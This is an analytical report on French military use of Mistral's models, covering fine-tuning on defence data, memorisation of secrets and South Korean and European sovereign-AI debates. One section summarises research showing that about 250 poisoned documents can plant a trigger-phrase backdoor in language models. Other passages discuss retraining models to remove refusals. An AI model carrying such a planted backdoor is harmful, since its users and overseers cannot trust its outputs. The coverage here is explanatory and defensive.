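The usual reply is that control and availability matter more. *Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi ?* (Rakt, 2026) presents Large 4 as a French AI for cybersecurity that nobody can cut off, not even Washington. The American decision of June 2026 to limit foreign access to two Anthropic models shows that the risk is real. The argument is convincing for most of what a headquarters does with text. Translating a report, searching manuals or drafting a supply order does not require the best model, and a slightly worse one that stays available is more useful than a better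 one that may be cut off in a crisis. For secret documents, the alternative to Mistral was always another model on the same closed network or no model at all, rather than an American model on an American server.

The argument is weaker where an opponent has a better model. Finding flaws in software is the obvious case, because the side that finds a flaw first can repair or exploit it. Controlling the weights does not remove the military disadvantage of doing this work more slowly. On Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which covers finding, reproducing and repairing flaws, Large 4 scored 51 per cent, while two Chinese open-weight models scored 56 and 57 per cent.

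Control does help with refusals. Maier notes that Large 4 came first on one of the index's tests, with 82 per cent, partly because Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused the task and scored close to zero. A developer that runs its own model decides what the model will refuse, which may include work that a defence ministry needs. An organisation that holds the weights can retrain the model to accept such tasks. Mistral also has a version with fewer restrictions for vetted partners, though it has not named the ministry as one of them.

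The ministry can keep using any model it holds a copy of, whoever made it, so availability alone is not a reason to choose Mistral. It could download DeepSeek or GLM-5.3, install it on Asgard and run it just as independently of its maker. But Mistral is subject to French law, its engineers can obtain French clearance, and the ministry can ask it about the model's origins. The last point matters on a secret network because nobody can yet inspect a trillion parameters and rule out hidden behaviour. It is a reason to trust the supplier more, but testing remains just as necessary.

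## Fine-tuning the models on defence data

Mistral promised to fine-tune models on defence data to meet operational needs, Marchandon reported, but the company did not name the models, the data or the needs. AMIAD already had some experience of this work from adapting GenIAl's chat model.

### Where a general model falls short

Developers train general models mostly on public text, in which French military language is rare. Abbreviations are the most obvious problem. In a ministry document, EMA means the defence staff (*état-major des armées*), but elsewhere in Europe it usually means the European Medicines Agency. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 128 abbreviations from ministry documents. Mistral 7B explained 3.9 per cent of them correctly, compared with 7 per cent for the larger Mistral Small and 10.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

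General models also mix up equipment. *Mistral Military 24B* (2026), racineai's documentation for its model tuned on military text, gives an example. When asked for the small four-rotor drone that French infantry use for close reconnaissance, an untuned Mistral model answered with the Patroller, a large long-endurance aircraft. Doctrine is harder still, because a staff officer needs the steps of the French Army's own planning method in the right order, and a plausible general answer is no use. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a NATO study group also stressed the need for accurate knowledge of military language and jargon, especially for chatbots.

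Military messages follow fixed formats so that people and machines can read them. In a NATO date-time group, 081430Z JAN 26 means 14:30 universal time on 8 January 2026. If a model writes the date in ordinary French, the receiving software may reject the message even if the date is correct.

The last problem is refusals. Developers train models to decline requests that look dangerous, as much of a soldier's ordinary work does. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the American company EdgeRunner AI, which had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. Among 31 general models, outright refusal rates ranged from 26 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

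*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin et al., 2026) found almost no refusals when it tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the American law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. Only six models refused any questions, and none refused more than nine (1.7 per cent). This is compatible with EdgeRunner's result, because EdgeRunner chose questions likely to provoke a refusal, whereas Johns and her colleagues removed violent wording by hand. A French headquarters would probably see few refusals in legal or administrative work and many more in questions about explosives or terrorist tactics.

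### Three stages of training

Continued pre-training repeats the first stage of a model's training on specialised text such as field manuals or regulations. It teaches the model vocabulary and facts, but not how to answer a question.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of questions and good answers. The program usually corrects only the model's predictions of the answer, so the model learns to write answers like those in the examples. This is the natural stage for teaching a message format.

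Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to be more likely to give the better answer and less likely to give the worse one, while limiting how much the model changes.

In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with 8 billion parameters, through all three stages. The team came from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, which funded most of the work. They first trained it on 107 million tokens of public American doctrine and government documents. For the second stage, they had language models write 255,000 question-and-answer pairs from doctrine and defence news. For the third, they had a model write worse versions of 19,000 of the answers, for instance by leaving something out or confusing similar terms.

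On 973 multiple-choice questions, the score rose from 72.0 per cent to 78.5 after continued pre-training, 85.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 86.0 after preference training. A version given only the last two stages scored 84.6, so continued pre-training added only 1.4 points to the final score. It may help more with French military text, which probably made up less of the base model's training data. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92.2 per cent without any special training, but it had also been used to check the test's answer key, which probably inflated its score.

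### Low-rank adaptation

Training all of a model's weights takes far more memory than running it. For each weight, the program has to store a correction, two running averages that steady the corrections, and usually a more precise copy of the weight. This comes to about 16 bytes per parameter. For the 1.05 trillion parameters of Mistral Large 4, that is 16.8 terabytes, which requires at least twelve servers with eight Nvidia B200 processors each.

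Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, a rectangular table of numbers. B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Their product, BA, has the same dimensions as W, so the two can be added together. The width of B, which is also the height of A, is called the rank. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16:

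- W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, which stay fixed.
- B has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers to train.
- A has 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers to train.

The program therefore trains 131,072 numbers, 0.78 per cent of the full 16,777,216. However, every row of the correction BA must be a mixture of the same 16 rows. Such a correction is usually enough to teach a style or a narrow task, but may be too limited for a large body of new facts. A higher rank allows more varied corrections, but increases the number of trained values in proportion.

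B normally starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, an operator can add BA permanently to W or keep it in a separate file, called an adapter, and load it when needed. An adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so if the ministry tuned Mistral Large 3 in early 2026, it would have to repeat the training for Large 4.

### When to look things up instead

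Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. A program first divides an archive into passages and indexes them by keyword and often also by meaning. When someone asks a question, the program finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The model then bases its answer on those passages.

Retrieval is a better choice than fine-tuning for facts that change, such as stock levels or the current version of a regulation. It can show users the source so they can check the answer. An administrator can delete a withdrawn document from the index in seconds, whereas removing its contents from trained weights generally requires retraining the model.

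Rousseau and colleagues trained models on ministry documents, including glossaries, and tested them on abbreviations. The best model explained 15.6 per cent of the abbreviations, four times its score before the training, but a simple search of the glossaries would find nearly all of them.

Retrieval fails when the search misses the right passage, which can easily happen if the user and the document use different jargon. It also makes each request longer and does little to reduce refusals. Sonar recordings and radar images contain no passages to quote, so a model that interprets them has to learn from examples. For text, it makes sense to try retrieval first and fine-tune for the problems that remain. Many systems use both, including EdgeRunner's own product.

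### Published tests of military fine-tuning

The experiment closest to the ministry's situation took place five months before the award, in a public challenge that AMIAD organised on adapting language models to defence. A joint team from Orange and the newspaper Ouest-France entered with Mistral 7B. AMIAD supplied about 9,000 documents from the ministry's website, French Wikipedia and internal sources. The 2,864 internal documents were mostly official bulletins, with some doctrine and reports on lessons from operations.

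Rousseau and colleagues trained six versions of the original model, and the table compares three of them with it. An AI judge marked the summaries out of 5, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Summaries | Defence multiple choice | Defence facts | Abbreviations | General knowledge (French) | Following instructions (French) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
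| Original | 3.24 | 57.5 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 48.6 | 51.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.86 | 64.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| Continued pre-training, then the same fine-tuning | 2.10 | 62.2 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 43.0 | 43.8 |
| As above, plus news articles and general examples | 3.66 | 65.6 | 11.3 | 14.8 | 42.6 | 53.6 |

Continued pre-training helped the model to recall facts but damaged its summaries, partly because they became rambling and repetitive. Even the best version correctly answered fewer than one factual question in seven. Mistral Small, which has over three times as many parameters, scored 68.1 per cent on the multiple-choice questions without tuning, better than any of the six. The gains may also be slightly exaggerated, because parts of the same document could appear in both the training and the test data.

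Training the last version in the table used about 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity, less than a full charge for most electric cars. The team used GPT-4.1-mini, an American model running on a server in Norway, to write most of the practice questions from the documents. This was presumably acceptable because the documents were not secret. To do the same with classified text, the ministry would need a capable model on its own closed network.

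racineai used LoRA to train a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 4 billion tokens of open military text in 30 languages. It scored 57.6 per cent on the developer's own 561-question test, compared with 50.9 for the original. Mistral Small 4, a newer general model, scored 58.1, which amounts to three more correct answers, and Mistral Large 3 scored 62.8. A buyer could have got the same improvement by waiting for the next general model, although the tuned one needs about a fifth of the memory.

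American work in this field goes back further. The US Army had tuned three versions of its TRACLM model by 2024, as Ruiz and Sell (2024) describe in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*. The best-known later result is from FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*. EdgeRunner tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model small enough for a good laptop, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records that other models had written from military documents. It then compared the result with GPT-5 on four tests:

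- infantry and other combat arms (180 questions);
- combat medicine (446);
- cyber operations (142);
- general military knowledge (5,000).

Each model took every test at three levels of reasoning effort, and another AI model marked the answers. Of the twelve comparisons, EdgeRunner's model won three, lost two and tied seven. A tie means only that the difference was too small to be sure of, though the company describes the overall result as parity. In cyber operations at medium effort, its model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, but this counted as a tie because there were so few questions. In combat medicine at high effort, it made about 69 per cent more errors, a clear loss. Its strongest result was on the 5,000 general questions, where it made about 5 per cent fewer errors than GPT-5 at both medium and high effort.

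EdgeRunner sells the model and keeps the tests private, although it offers to let American military staff and civil servants audit them. Its main results omit the untuned gpt-oss-20b's scores on the military tests, so they do not show how much the tuning improved performance.

The company's later refusal test suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model about military subjects without making it more willing to discuss them. Untuned gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0 per cent of the veterans' questions, and EdgeRunner 20B, which had been tuned on over a million military examples, refused 96.7 per cent. A version of Mistral Small 3.2 that EdgeRunner had tuned refused only 34 per cent. FitzGerald and colleagues did not test the original Mistral model, so the lower rate could be due to Mistral's training, EdgeRunner's or both.

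None of these results shows how well fine-tuning works for the French forces. Park's team and EdgeRunner used American material in English, and the Orange team used a small, fairly old model. All three tested how well models answered questions, not whether they helped a headquarters plan better or a workshop repair engines faster. There appear to be no comparable public scores for a model tuned for the French forces.

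### Forge

Mistral launched Forge, its product for custom training, in March 2026, three months after the award. Forge covers all the stages above, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its attempts at tasks. It can also generate training examples, which helps customers that cannot send their documents to an outside model. Mistral AI's *Concevez des modèles d'IA qui comprennent votre entreprise* also lists LoRA, tests that detect lost abilities and a way to return to an earlier version.

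Customers can train on Mistral's computers or their own. If they use their own, Mistral charges a licence fee but nothing for computing. Customers can also pay Mistral to prepare data or to have its scientists work alongside their staff. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, gave these terms in VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. She argued that ordinary fine-tuning services are good enough for a prototype but seldom reach the performance customers want. The published tests only partly support her claim, since supervised fine-tuning produced most of the gain in Park's experiment.

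Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge* lists DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, as a customer, along with ASML, Ericsson and the European Space Agency. The French ministry is not on the list. The framework agreement covers software and services that Mistral has developed, so the ministry could probably order Forge, but neither side has confirmed an order.

### Secrets inside the weights

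A model trained many times on the same passage may learn to reproduce it word for word. In 2020, researchers recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by generating a lot of text and picking out samples that looked memorised. Some contained people's contact details. Researchers later found that larger models memorise more, and that repetition in the training data greatly increases the risk.

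Military fine-tuning collections are small, and developers train on them several times. EdgeRunner got its best results with five to ten passes over the data. Settings that help a model learn a manual may also make it more likely to memorise secret information in the text.

Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates, as Park and colleagues did for quality reasons, and by deleting names and coordinates before training. They can also plant invented secrets in the data and try to extract them afterwards. A stricter method, differential privacy, limits how much any one example can affect the weights and adds random noise, which somewhat reduces accuracy. None of these methods proves that a particular fact is absent from the model. The safe rule is therefore to classify the tuned weights at the level of the most sensitive document used in training. A model tuned on *Secret* reports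 could not move to Intradef, even if the tuning were meant only to improve the style of letters.

Limiting access to people with the right level of clearance is also not enough, because anyone who can question the model can try to extract anything it has learned. An archive can restrict each document to the people with a reason to know it, but a single set of weights has no separate access controls for each document.

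The Pentagon faces the same difficulty. In March 2026 it was planning secure sites where AI companies could train models on classified data. Until then, The Decoder reported, models were allowed to read such data but not to learn from it, and the Pentagon intended to try unclassified data first. Experts told MIT Technology Review that leaks to the public internet were manageable but that information passing between military departments was harder to control, according to daily.dev's summary, *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. A model might, for example, reveal an agent's identity to someone in another department.

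Adapters offer a partial solution. The ministry could keep one base model, train a separate adapter for each restricted group, and have the serving software load only the one a user may access. Adapters are small, so they take little memory. But no single model would then learn from all the groups' data, and Rondepierre wanted to bring separated data together. Retrieval suits that goal better, because the program can search several archives and still check the user's rights to each document.

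### Poisoned data and lost skills

An attacker who can add documents to the training data may be able to plant hidden behaviour. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the experiment did not show that subtler behaviour, such as underestimating one type of missile, would be as easy to plant.

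Internal archives are hard for an outsider to reach, so open sources are probably the greater danger. A collection of military text from the web may include pages that a hostile government wrote to corrupt models trained on them. The best defences are simple: using sources of known origin, recording who changed each file, and comparing the tuned model with the original on the same questions. These checks make an attack harder but not impossible. The ministry's innovation agency and cyber command also ran a competition on securing AI systems more broadly, and rewarded two solutions in April 2025 (Ministère des Armées, *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025).

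A loss of general ability is more likely than sabotage and easier to measure. In the Orange experiment, the version with continued pre-training lost about six points on general knowledge in French and eight on following instructions. Park's team found a smaller loss. The average score on the five general tests run on both the original and final models fell from 63.95 to 63.44.

The usual remedy is to mix general examples into the specialised data. The Orange team added 5,891 general examples in French to one of its versions. This raised the score for following instructions from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent, slightly above the original model's, but general knowledge hardly recovered. Keeping adjustments to the weights small also helps. When EdgeRunner made the adjustments ten times larger in otherwise identical runs, errors on the combat-arms test rose more than fourfold. With EdgeRunner's final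 settings, FitzGerald and colleagues found a significant loss in only one of eighteen comparisons on general tests, in school mathematics at low reasoning effort.

racineai tried another approach and merged its tuned model with Mistral's ordinary chat version to keep its conversational skills. It published no general test scores, so it is hard to tell how well this worked.

### Who sees the data and who owns the result

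Salamanca told VentureBeat that when customers train on their own machines, "we don't see anything of it". This can be true of Mistral's own systems, but a scientist it places with a customer to correct a model's mistakes on intelligence reports will usually need to read some of those reports.

The ministry can avoid this by having AMIAD do the training. The agency has a foundation models team that designs and trains large models on text, speech, underwater sound and radar images, according to the Ministère des Armées job notice *Ingénieur IA spécialisé en modèles de fondation F/H*. Its members need security clearance and use Asgard, which AMIAD says has 1,024 Nvidia B200s. If that figure counts individual processors, training every weight of Mistral Large 4 would need at least a tenth of the machine, so Asgard could handle even this compute-intensive method.

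Mistral could still supply the base model, software and advice, and test its methods on unclassified documents before AMIAD repeats them on secret ones. If Mistral's engineers need to see the secret documents, the ministry can clear them individually. The Pentagon also plans to require clearance for company staff. AMIAD and Mistral have not made public which of these arrangements they use, and Mistral does not mention fine-tuning or access to data on its April 2026 page about the collaboration.

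Ownership of the tuned weights is just as unclear. The ministry keeps its rights in its documents and Mistral keeps its rights in the original model, but the tuned weights come from both. Mistral promises Forge customers control over their models, which is not quite the same as ownership. If the ministry starts from a model under the Apache 2.0 licence, such as Large 3, it may keep, change and share the result without asking Mistral. With a closed model, these rights depend on the contract. With LoRA, the ministry could own the adapter and Mistral the base model, but the ministry could not use the adapter if it lost the right to run the base model.

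Whatever the contract says, secrecy prevents Mistral from taking weights tuned on secret data off a classified network and reusing them for another customer. But its engineers will remember which methods worked and may apply them elsewhere, including in the company's work with Helsing. For the ministry, the more important contract terms are those that determine whether it may train the tuned models further and give them to another contractor to maintain.

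## How other countries read the agreement in 2026

South Korea is building its own large language models and wants its armed forces to use them, but searches in Korean and English found no South Korean official statement, editorial or news article that uses the French agreement to argue for domestic models in defence. Such a text may well exist, since search engines cover the Korean-language press poorly.

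Korean officials more often pointed to American wars. On 6 March, Yoo (2026) reported in *Reported US military AI use underscores need for sovereign AI* that a top presidential policy adviser wanted South Korea to strengthen its sovereign AI urgently. The adviser cited reports that US forces had used AI in Venezuela and Iran, and thought the United States was unlikely to share such technology. On 18 March, Yoo (2026) reported in *AI's battlefield rise from Ukraine to Iran driving South Korean defense overhaul* that officials thought AI could become a deterrent comparable to nuclear weapons.

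France and South Korea had an opportunity to discuss the agreement in April, when Mensch accompanied President Emmanuel Macron to Seoul. On 3 April, at his request, Mensch met the vice chair of South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee and the president's AI secretary. They agreed that sovereign AI was central to national competitiveness, according to DigitalToday, whose report does not mention defence. Vautrin met her Korean counterpart, Ahn Gyu-back, the same day. *Strengthening Complementary Cooperation in Defense and Defense Industry* (2026), from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, includes North Korea's nuclear weapons and stability in the Indo-Pacific among its headline points, but not AI.

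A column about the visit, BizHankook's *A 33-Year-Old Startup Founder Next to Lee Jae-yong*, comes closest to using France as an argument. The columnist asked whether South Korea was ready to put young AI companies at the front of its diplomacy, as Macron had done with Mensch. He stressed that researchers founded Mistral on their own and the market recognised their skill before the state held a "strategic umbrella" over the company. He did not cite the military contract as an example of that umbrella, though it would have been a good one. He also overstated the CLOUD Act, warning that American law reaches a defence company's design data on any American-run cloud, without exception.

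### South Korea's programme for its own models

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build "independent" foundation models, large general models that others can adapt to particular uses. Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI led the teams. The state supplies graphics processors and data, and the ministry planned to evaluate the models about every six months until two teams remained.

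The first evaluation, on 15 January 2026, came a week after the French announcement. SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage advanced. NC AI scored too low, and Naver Cloud failed the independence test because part of its model used weights from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. In February the ministry added a fourth team, led by the start-up Motif Technologies. SK Telecom was still in the programme in May.

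South Korea was planning domestic AI for defence before the French agreement, so the agreement did not start this policy, although it may have encouraged people who already supported it. In July 2025 the defence company Hanwha Systems signed a memorandum with more than ten universities and AI companies to make the country self-reliant in defence AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*. On 3 December, 13 days before France notified Mistral of its contract, Korean ministries announced a memorandum on AI in defence and industry. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Ministries Join Forces to Accelerate AI Transformation* reports that the work was to build on an independent foundation model.

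The Korean defence ministry took a more concrete step on 14 May 2026, when it signed a memorandum with the science ministry and SK Telecom to develop a defence model from the company's foundation model. The defence ministry had already won a share of the state's graphics processors for the project. According to DigitalToday, it planned to begin with a lightweight version in the second quarter, use it for tests and keep training it. Like AMIAD's March 2025 protocol with Mistral, the memorandum is a statement of intent, not a purchase. w.media's *South Korea's Defense Ministry signs MoU with SK Telecom* (2026) describes the data it covers as publicly available defence data, so the project does not yet show how a Korean model would handle secrets.

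The two teams that lost in January have also gone into defence. *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026) reported that Naver Cloud set up a military AI group in early June, its first unit devoted entirely to the armed forces. Naver plans to link central military data centres to small ones at frontline bases, on ships and in mobile command posts, so that the models keep working when the network fails. Like Mistral, it also offers engineers who work alongside the customer. NC AI and the arms manufacturer Hyundai Rotem won a place in a state project to develop a simulator and modular robots for future battlefields. NC AI will build a world model, which predicts how a physical scene will change, so that robots can practise in simulation.

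South Korea has kept several possible suppliers of military AI in competition, whereas the French ministry has announced a ministry-wide agreement with only one maker of language models. Competition should help the Korean ministry get lower prices, but it also divides a limited supply of processors and specialists among several companies, none of which sells as much abroad as Mistral.

### The case for a national defence model

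Taken together, the Korean statements amount to an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Defence data cannot leave the country.
2. Foreign suppliers can withdraw their models.
3. The armed forces therefore need a national model.

The premise about data is sound for anything secret. The Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls* mentions significant Korean concern about sending sensitive data overseas. But the premise is a reason to restrict where a model runs and who operates it, not who trained it. Naver's small data centres on ships could run a French or American open-weight model as well as a Korean one, without any data leaving the ship.

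The evidence that foreign suppliers could withdraw access became much stronger in June 2026, when Anthropic cut off foreign users of its most advanced models on the US government's orders. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models* (The Korea Times, 2026) connected the ban with calls for South Korea to develop its own foundation model. The technology chief of HyperAccel, a Korean chip company, expected access to return soon, but said that Washington could reimpose such controls at any time and that a country without its own models faced a severe security risk. The head of Upstage drew a similar lesson, though The Next Web points out that his company stands to gain if South Korea decides to rely on models it controls (*Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says*).

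The ban is a very good reason for an army not to depend on a model it can reach only through a foreign company's servers, but a much weaker reason to reject foreign models whose weights the army can hold.

In *What are the minimum requirements for sovereign AI?*, Im (2026), a senior research fellow at a Korean financial research institute, proposes three conditions. A country must be able to keep its core AI functions running for a certain time after a foreign government or company cuts it off. Domestic law must govern the data and the responsibility for the models. The country must also be able to run its systems without foreign technical help and switch to other models or computers when necessary.

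An American model on an American server fails the first condition, as the June ban showed. A foreign open-weight model on a Korean military computer can satisfy all three if Korean engineers know how to run it and have tested a replacement. A Korean model could still fail if it depended on foreign processors or cloud services that its operators could not replace. Im concludes that a country can have some sovereignty with foreign models, but he counts defence among the core areas where the state must control the data and the operation of the systems and have some computing power of its own.

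Hanwha Systems has in effect tried the foreign open-weight option. It defined sovereign AI as a system that a country or company can operate and control independently, using its own infrastructure and data. Under that definition, the model need not be Korean. Hanwha later funded the SALUTE experiments, which fine-tuned a Chinese model on public documents. They show that Korean engineers can specialise a foreign model without its maker's help, but not that the Korean forces would accept such a model on a secret network.

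The science ministry applies a stricter standard. It rejected Naver's model because some of the weights came from Alibaba, although Alibaba could not have withdrawn weights that Naver already held. The standard suits a programme meant to teach Korean companies to train models from scratch. It would be too strict for military purchases, because it would exclude models that the forces could control.

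There are still decent arguments for a national model. Foreign developers may stop publishing weights, and a country that has never trained a large model would then struggle to build a replacement. A government can also question a domestic developer more easily about how it trained a model. Foreign models may contain too little information about Korea, though fine-tuning and searchable archives can correct some of that. These arguments support keeping at least one capable domestic developer as insurance, but not making the forces use its model for every task, especially if they can install a better foreign one.

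In The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*, Choi Byungho of Korea University says South Korea should use American models as much as possible for security, but develop its own for cyber defence. This division is sensible because the US government is particularly likely to restrict models that are good at finding flaws in software. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Building AI Defence Sovereignty Through Partnership* instead favours cooperation between Canada and South Korea, which would spread the cost but leave each country partly dependent on the other.

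Under an agreement with Mistral, Naver itself will offer the French company's latest models to Korean customers on its cloud, The Korea Times reported. The two companies plan to focus on manufacturing and do not present the agreement as a defence project. A model on Naver's commercial cloud would in any case be unusable on a closed military network.

### RSIS on France as a supplier

In an April 2026 commentary on French military AI as a whole, RSIS sees France as seeking military customers for its AI. South Korea could in theory become one. The commentary notes that the ministry prefers Mistral's models to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not discuss the framework agreement, so it is at most an indirect reaction.

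RSIS expects France to gain a form of operational autonomy it calls "bounded sovereignty", in which the state controls its systems through its own institutions and defence companies but still buys foreign hardware. France can then offer the same kind of control to countries that do not want to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. RSIS calls this "third way" a strategy of differentiation, since France cannot match either power in scale. France also hopes to influence the rules for military AI by hosting events such as the 2025 Paris summit.

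According to the commentary, this ambition is limited because France has less capital to invest, makes few advanced chips and has less computing power. The commentary's budget figures are unreliable. It puts the defence AI budget at $150 million and says that doubling it will bring it to $2.3 billion, but doubling $150 million would give $300 million.

The wider argument is stronger. Buying from France would give another country's ministry a second source of models, though not of chips. A ministry that obtained the model weights would be protected if Washington restricted American models or if Paris later fell out with the ministry's government. One that used Mistral's servers in France would depend on France instead of the United States. That may be a good exchange for an EU member, but it is less obviously good for South Korea, whose main military ally is the United States.

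Luxembourg is the clearest example of a foreign government buying what RSIS describes, and it did so before France signed its own agreement. Its strategic partnership with Mistral of 17 June 2025 included a contract between the company and Luxembourg's defence minister. According to the Government of Luxembourg, under the contract Mistral will work closely with the Luxembourg Armed Forces to bring more advanced AI tools into their work. All the partnership's systems run on site so that sensitive data stays under the state's exclusive control.

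Luxembourg has published more about the civil side of the partnership. The Government of Luxembourg's *Kickoff of the national campaign on artificial intelligence "AI4LUX"* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the government had installed Mistral's software on its own premises and was about to give all civil servants a chatbot that could handle sensitive information. They would also be able to use it to build agents for routine tasks. The announcement does not mention the armed forces. In April, Mistral AI's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026) still described the military contract in the future tense. The forces may be using Mistral's tools without having announced it, but there is no public evidence of this or of the contract's value.

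Luxembourg has only about a thousand soldiers, and a country of its size could hardly train a competitive model itself. For such a state, running a foreign model on domestic computers is the realistic form of sovereignty. Luxembourg's contract therefore supports RSIS's view that France has something to sell, but it provides little evidence about whether a larger military power would buy it.

Elsewhere, France's partners have been more hesitant. France failed to get European funding for Arcadia, the command system it is developing with Mistral, Thales, Safran and others, because the project seemed too typically French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). The refusal was provisional, and the shortlisted bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries. Even so, other Europeans may worry about becoming dependent on a French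 system, as France does about American ones.

Germany's record with Mistral is mixed. The defence company Helsing works with Mistral, but Gerke reports in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* that the German state has withdrawn from a project with Mistral and the German software company SAP. That project concerned public administration, so the withdrawal does not show how Germany views the French military agreement.

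Mistral's expansion in Asia also appears to be mainly commercial. In June 2026 it was recruiting in Seoul for a senior post selling to and advising companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Europe's OpenAI" Lands in Korea... Mistral AI Posts Job Openings in Seoul*. Mistral had no Asian branch at the time. It was also hiring in Singapore, whose defence research organisation is already a Forge customer.

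### Comments on the agreement itself

Most direct comment on the agreement came from the trade press. Army Recognition treated it as a military development that would speed up staff work and operational decisions. TechRepublic, an American technology site, covered it more as a commercial victory for Mistral. No German, British or American official seems to have commented on it publicly.

The boldest interpretation came from Ukraine, where razomua.media's *French Army Signs Contract With Mistral AI* called the agreement a precedent for the whole European Union. Luxembourg's defence minister had signed with Mistral six months earlier, so the French agreement was not the first of its kind. It could still be an important example, since the French forces are far larger and the agreement is open to most of the ministry. The article also gives the hypothetical example of a corporal who needs several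 hours for an intelligence report that Mistral could process in minutes. It presents this as the ministry's reasoning, but the ministry has published no such estimate.

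## The civil administration's course: Albert, then Mistral

France's civil ministries also came to use Mistral's models, but they began with Albert, a generative AI service that the state built itself. DINUM, the digital directorate that serves them, started work on Albert in 2023. Its director, Stéphanie Schaer, told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that DINUM had 250 staff and a budget of some €55 million (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). That is about the size that AMIAD hoped to reach by the end of 2026.

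### What DINUM built

DINUM made Albert's first models by fine-tuning open-weight ones. Two of the fine-tuned models appear on the page of AgentPublic, the French administration's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Guillaume Tell started from a version of Mistral 7B that another developer had already tuned for conversation, and Albert Light started from Llama 2, made by the American company Meta. Albert therefore used Mistral's weights from its early days, well before DINUM had any agreement with the company. DINUM could download them without paying Mistral.

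The government first planned to use Albert at France services counters, where people get help with benefits, taxes and other paperwork. In April 2024, the government's *L’État s’engage pour rendre l’action publique plus simple, plus efficace* promised Albert to volunteer advisers there within months. It was to give tailored answers and show its sources.

Results from the counters do not seem to be public. The same press release gives a satisfaction rate of 74 per cent, but for a different trial. IGAS's *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by three state inspectorates, found that staff who answer users' comments on the Services publics + website now reply in three days on average instead of 19. The inspectors credit AI-powered document search in general, so the faster replies may not be due to Albert.

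DINUM has probably dropped the counter tool. In September 2026 its website listed three AI tools for staff: a chat program called L'Assistant, AI functions in its office software, and Transcripts, which turns recordings into text. None is specific to the counters. DINUM has also retired Albert Conversation, its earlier chat program for civil servants, which was a modified copy of the free program Open WebUI. Its source code, listed as Etalab's *albert-conversation*, was last changed in April 2026, and the project is now archived.

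The part that survives is Albert API, a service for ministries' software developers. An API lets one program use another. A developer's program sends text to Albert, which passes it to a model and returns the answer. The service can also search documents, read scanned pages and transcribe speech. According to DINUM's *Albert API*, it runs at Outscale, a French cloud company owned by Dassault Systèmes, and will soon also run on Nubo, the finance ministry's own cloud. More than 70 public projects use it and together make over 100,000 requests a week. That averages only about 1,400 per project, so many are probably small or still experimental. In September DINUM was still finalising a version with security approval for the state's internal data.

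Most of the models on Albert are now foreign. DINUM's *Modèles disponibles* gives the line-up for autumn 2026:

- The large general-purpose model is gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI.
- DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, was due to replace another Chinese model for programming at the end of October. DINUM warns that it may censor some answers and advises against using it for general conversation.
- Google's Gemma 4 was due to replace Mistral Small 3.2 on 1 December.
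- Ministral 3 8B, a small model for simple tasks, would then be the only Mistral model open to all of Albert's users.

The much more capable Mistral Medium 3.5 is available only to partner ministries that ask for it. DINUM suggests that everyone else use the OpenAI model instead.

### The trial of Mistral Medium

By the spring of 2025, DINUM was looking for commercial products. Its *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA* invited companies with working generative AI products to come forward by 15 May, partly to extend the technology behind Albert. The same year, Laurent Marcangeli, then the minister for the civil service, announced a partnership with Mistral to equip 10,000 civil servants. The eventual goal, according to Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026), was to offer Le Chat to all 5.7 million public employees, including hospital and local government staff.

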